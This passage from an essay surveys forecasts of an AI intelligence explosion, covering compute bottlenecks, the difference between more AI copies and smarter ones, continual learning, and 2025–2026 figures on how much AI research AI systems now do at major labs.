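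Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how replaceable computing power is, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Chan and colleagues conclude from the available data that a software explosion isn't possible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but might be if researchers can learn enough from small experiments. Josephson, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, reports that the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale also take the most computing power to find and check, which is a reason to doubt that small experiments are enough.

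Cunningham and colleagues avoid part of this difficulty by asking how much each improvement in AI systems has to help researchers for progress to sustain its own acceleration. They measure capability in points on Epoch AI's index, where one point is about the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8. Their rough estimate is that each point has to make research at least 15 percent more productive. Scores rose by 16 points between early 2025 and Opus 4.8. Anthropic's engineers reported in a survey that AI made them four times as productive over that period, but even that would be a gain of only 9 percent per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the survey figure is probably too high, but that the gain per point is rising.

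### More researchers or better ones

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, objects that models of this kind don't describe an intelligence explosion. When efficiency rises, the same chips can run more copies of an equally able system, which Ord calls a "labour explosion". The extra copies add almost nothing to intelligence defined as knowledge and don't change intelligence defined as learning efficiency. Any growth in either has to come from what the copies discover.

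The Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) also starts its forecast from the number of workers. It predicts that the effective workforce of each leading AI company will grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands within a year or two, and that these workers will become more capable each month. How much the larger workforce matters depends on how capable the workers become. Ho and Whitfill remark that an infinite number of copies of GPT-2 would probably have little effect on the world.

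Replacing efficiency with intelligence in the models could raise or lower $r$. If one brilliant researcher can do what a million mediocre ones can't, better systems would add more to research than the models account for, and $r$ would be higher. But intelligence has plausibly grown much more slowly than algorithmic efficiency, which would make $r$ lower. So an estimate of $r$ above 1 for efficiency doesn't show that intelligence would accelerate. Ord regards the efficiency models as something like a lower limit on what might happen, since AI systems could work on becoming more intelligent whenever that was more productive.

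Ord also considers which conclusions hold when the scale changes. A quantity that rises to infinity also does so on a logarithmic scale, as in the growth equations earlier, but an infinite value on one measure can correspond to an ordinary value on another. If the average time between a system's mistakes on one kind of task goes to infinity, its accuracy on those tasks reaches 100 percent, but it may still be unable to do anything else.

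Ord adds that growth can't reach infinity unless the time needed to build each new version shrinks toward zero. In a 1985 model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, computers double in speed after two years, then after one year, then after six months, and become infinitely fast after four years. If no step can take less than three months, computers still become 32 times as fast in the first four years, but after that they speed up 16-fold every year and never become infinitely fast. That growth would still be fast enough to transform the world.

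Some forecasts avoid choosing a scale for intelligence by measuring progress in years at the past pace. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* assumes that software accounts for half of recent AI progress, that the supply of computing power stays fixed, and that research labor grows in proportion to software quality. Its summary gives about a 60 percent chance that an explosion would compress more than three years of progress into less than one year, and about a 20 percent chance that it would compress more than ten. Forecasters can use this unit without saying how much intelligence a year of progress adds, but they still have to agree on what another ten years at the past pace would have brought. Someone who tracks learning efficiency might expect much less from those years than someone who tracks benchmark scores.

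### Learning on the job

The results of the software models don't depend on whether a system can learn after its release. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in 2025 that this ability is the main thing current systems lack. An employee becomes useful over months by noticing mistakes, absorbing feedback and learning how a particular workplace operates, while a language model starts each session where it started the last. Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after the first mistake and writing better instructions for the next one, a method that would teach nobody to play, however good the instructions became.

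Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a similar case in an interview with Patel that November. He said models generalize far worse than people. He compared them to a student who becomes excellent at competitive programming after practicing for 10,000 hours, and said a student who does well after 100 hours will probably go further in life. He hoped to build a superintelligence more like a brilliant teenager who knows little and learns each job than a system that already knows every job.

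Both men judged AI by learning efficiency, which made them more cautious about the near future than people who looked at test scores, but also gave them a reason to expect rapid growth later. If 10,000 copies of a system each worked in a different office for a week and pooled what they learned, the system would gain 192 years of experience. Patel thought this could look like an intelligence explosion even if no AI system did any AI research. However, pooling may be difficult, since averaging the weights of separately trained networks usually fails.

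Steven Byrnes, whose estimates of the brain's knowledge appeared earlier, argued in 2025 that the human brain shows a much better learning algorithm is possible, one that can work out an unfamiliar subject without millions of human examples. He expects researchers to find something like it eventually, and doesn't expect it to be a language model. An early version might look unimpressive because it would have learned very little. But a small amount of further research might take it far beyond human ability, and the chips to run it would already exist.

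This is the clearest case in which the choice between the two kinds of definition affects how early a forecaster is warned. A forecaster who tracked knowledge would rank Byrnes's new system far below existing language models until shortly before it overtook them. One who tracked learning efficiency might notice the system much earlier, if someone ran the right test.

If Josephson's finding also holds for new kinds of AI, discovering the best algorithms will take a lot of computing power, so a small group is unlikely to do it unnoticed. The known gains in learning efficiency have also been modest, such as the roughly fivefold saving in text that Kim, Kotha and colleagues reported. Byrnes can answer that these results come from existing kinds of neural network and are weak evidence about a different kind. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI systems with only narrow capabilities might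 discover a learning algorithm that needs few examples and keeps updating a model's weights after release, so that narrow progress could quickly become broad.

Drexler's work suggests another reply, that individual systems may not need to learn on the job. A company can collect experience from millions of uses, filter it, and train the next version on it. The company's whole operation would then be learning, with a delay of weeks or months. This suits tasks that many customers share better than knowledge that matters in only one office, which a customer may not want to hand over.

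Developers have built partial substitutes for continual learning. Coding agents condense long sessions into written summaries and continue from them. Patel found that one agent would undo an improvement they had worked out together, because the summary left out the reason for it. The adapted setup in which OpenAI's models completed ARC-AGI-3 uses a similar method. Such methods clearly help within a task, but they don't change the model's weights. In August 2026, Ord still listed continual learning among the abilities a system might lack even with a perfect score on METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete.

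### AI doing AI research in 2026

AI systems now do a substantial share of the work at the companies that build them. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures, in which the share of the company's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. OpenAI estimated in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published in November, that its agents completed 46 percent of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23 percent in March.

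If intelligence means knowledge or skill, OpenAI's figures show substantial growth in seven months. The results varied widely between kinds of work, from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users. One would expect such differences if the agents have learned some parts of the job much better than others. The overall success rate can double at most once more because it can't exceed 100 percent. The ratio of successes to failures, which has no upper limit, almost tripled.

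The same figures show very little about learning efficiency. An agent could complete a three-hour task because it quickly understood an unfamiliar problem or because its training had covered many similar ones. A better test would give agents a series of related tasks in a new codebase and measure whether they did better on the twentieth than on the first. It would also compare any improvement with a new employee's.

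Google DeepMind reported in October that AI hadn't significantly sped up its own progress, although it wrote most of the company's production code. DeepMind's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, and a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. Yet in an interview published in late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains.

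These statements are compatible if Kavukcuoglu meant that AI helps to build better AI, which is the loosest of the usages that METR's researchers collected. Feedback can contribute a lot to progress without accelerating it, especially if each improvement is harder to find than the last. Burtsev adds that self-amplification can begin before any speed-up is visible, and that rapid progress can occur without self-amplification. A steady index is therefore weak evidence about what comes next, but better evidence against the claim that an explosion had already begun by October, at least in the skills the index measures. It can't show whether DeepMind's models were learning more from each example, because a company can also raise such an index by supplying more examples.

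In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also from November, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan accept that capabilities will keep improving quickly and that AI may automate AI research. But they expect the pace of AI's effects to depend mainly on how fast people and organizations change. They also see a growing gap between AI's abilities on tasks with checkable answers and its abilities on open-ended tasks. Their forecast is about AI's effects on society, so it could hold even if algorithmic efficiency grew explosively.

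Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan's forecast fits best with systems that know a great deal but learn little after release. An organization that buys such a system has to rearrange its work, write down what its staff know, and find out where the system fails. A system that learned on the job as well as a capable new employee could do much of that adjusting itself. Laws, budgets and trust would still take time to change, but one of the main reasons to expect a slow transition would be weaker. The forecast therefore depends more on how soon AI systems can learn an unfamiliar job by doing it than on how much they come to know.
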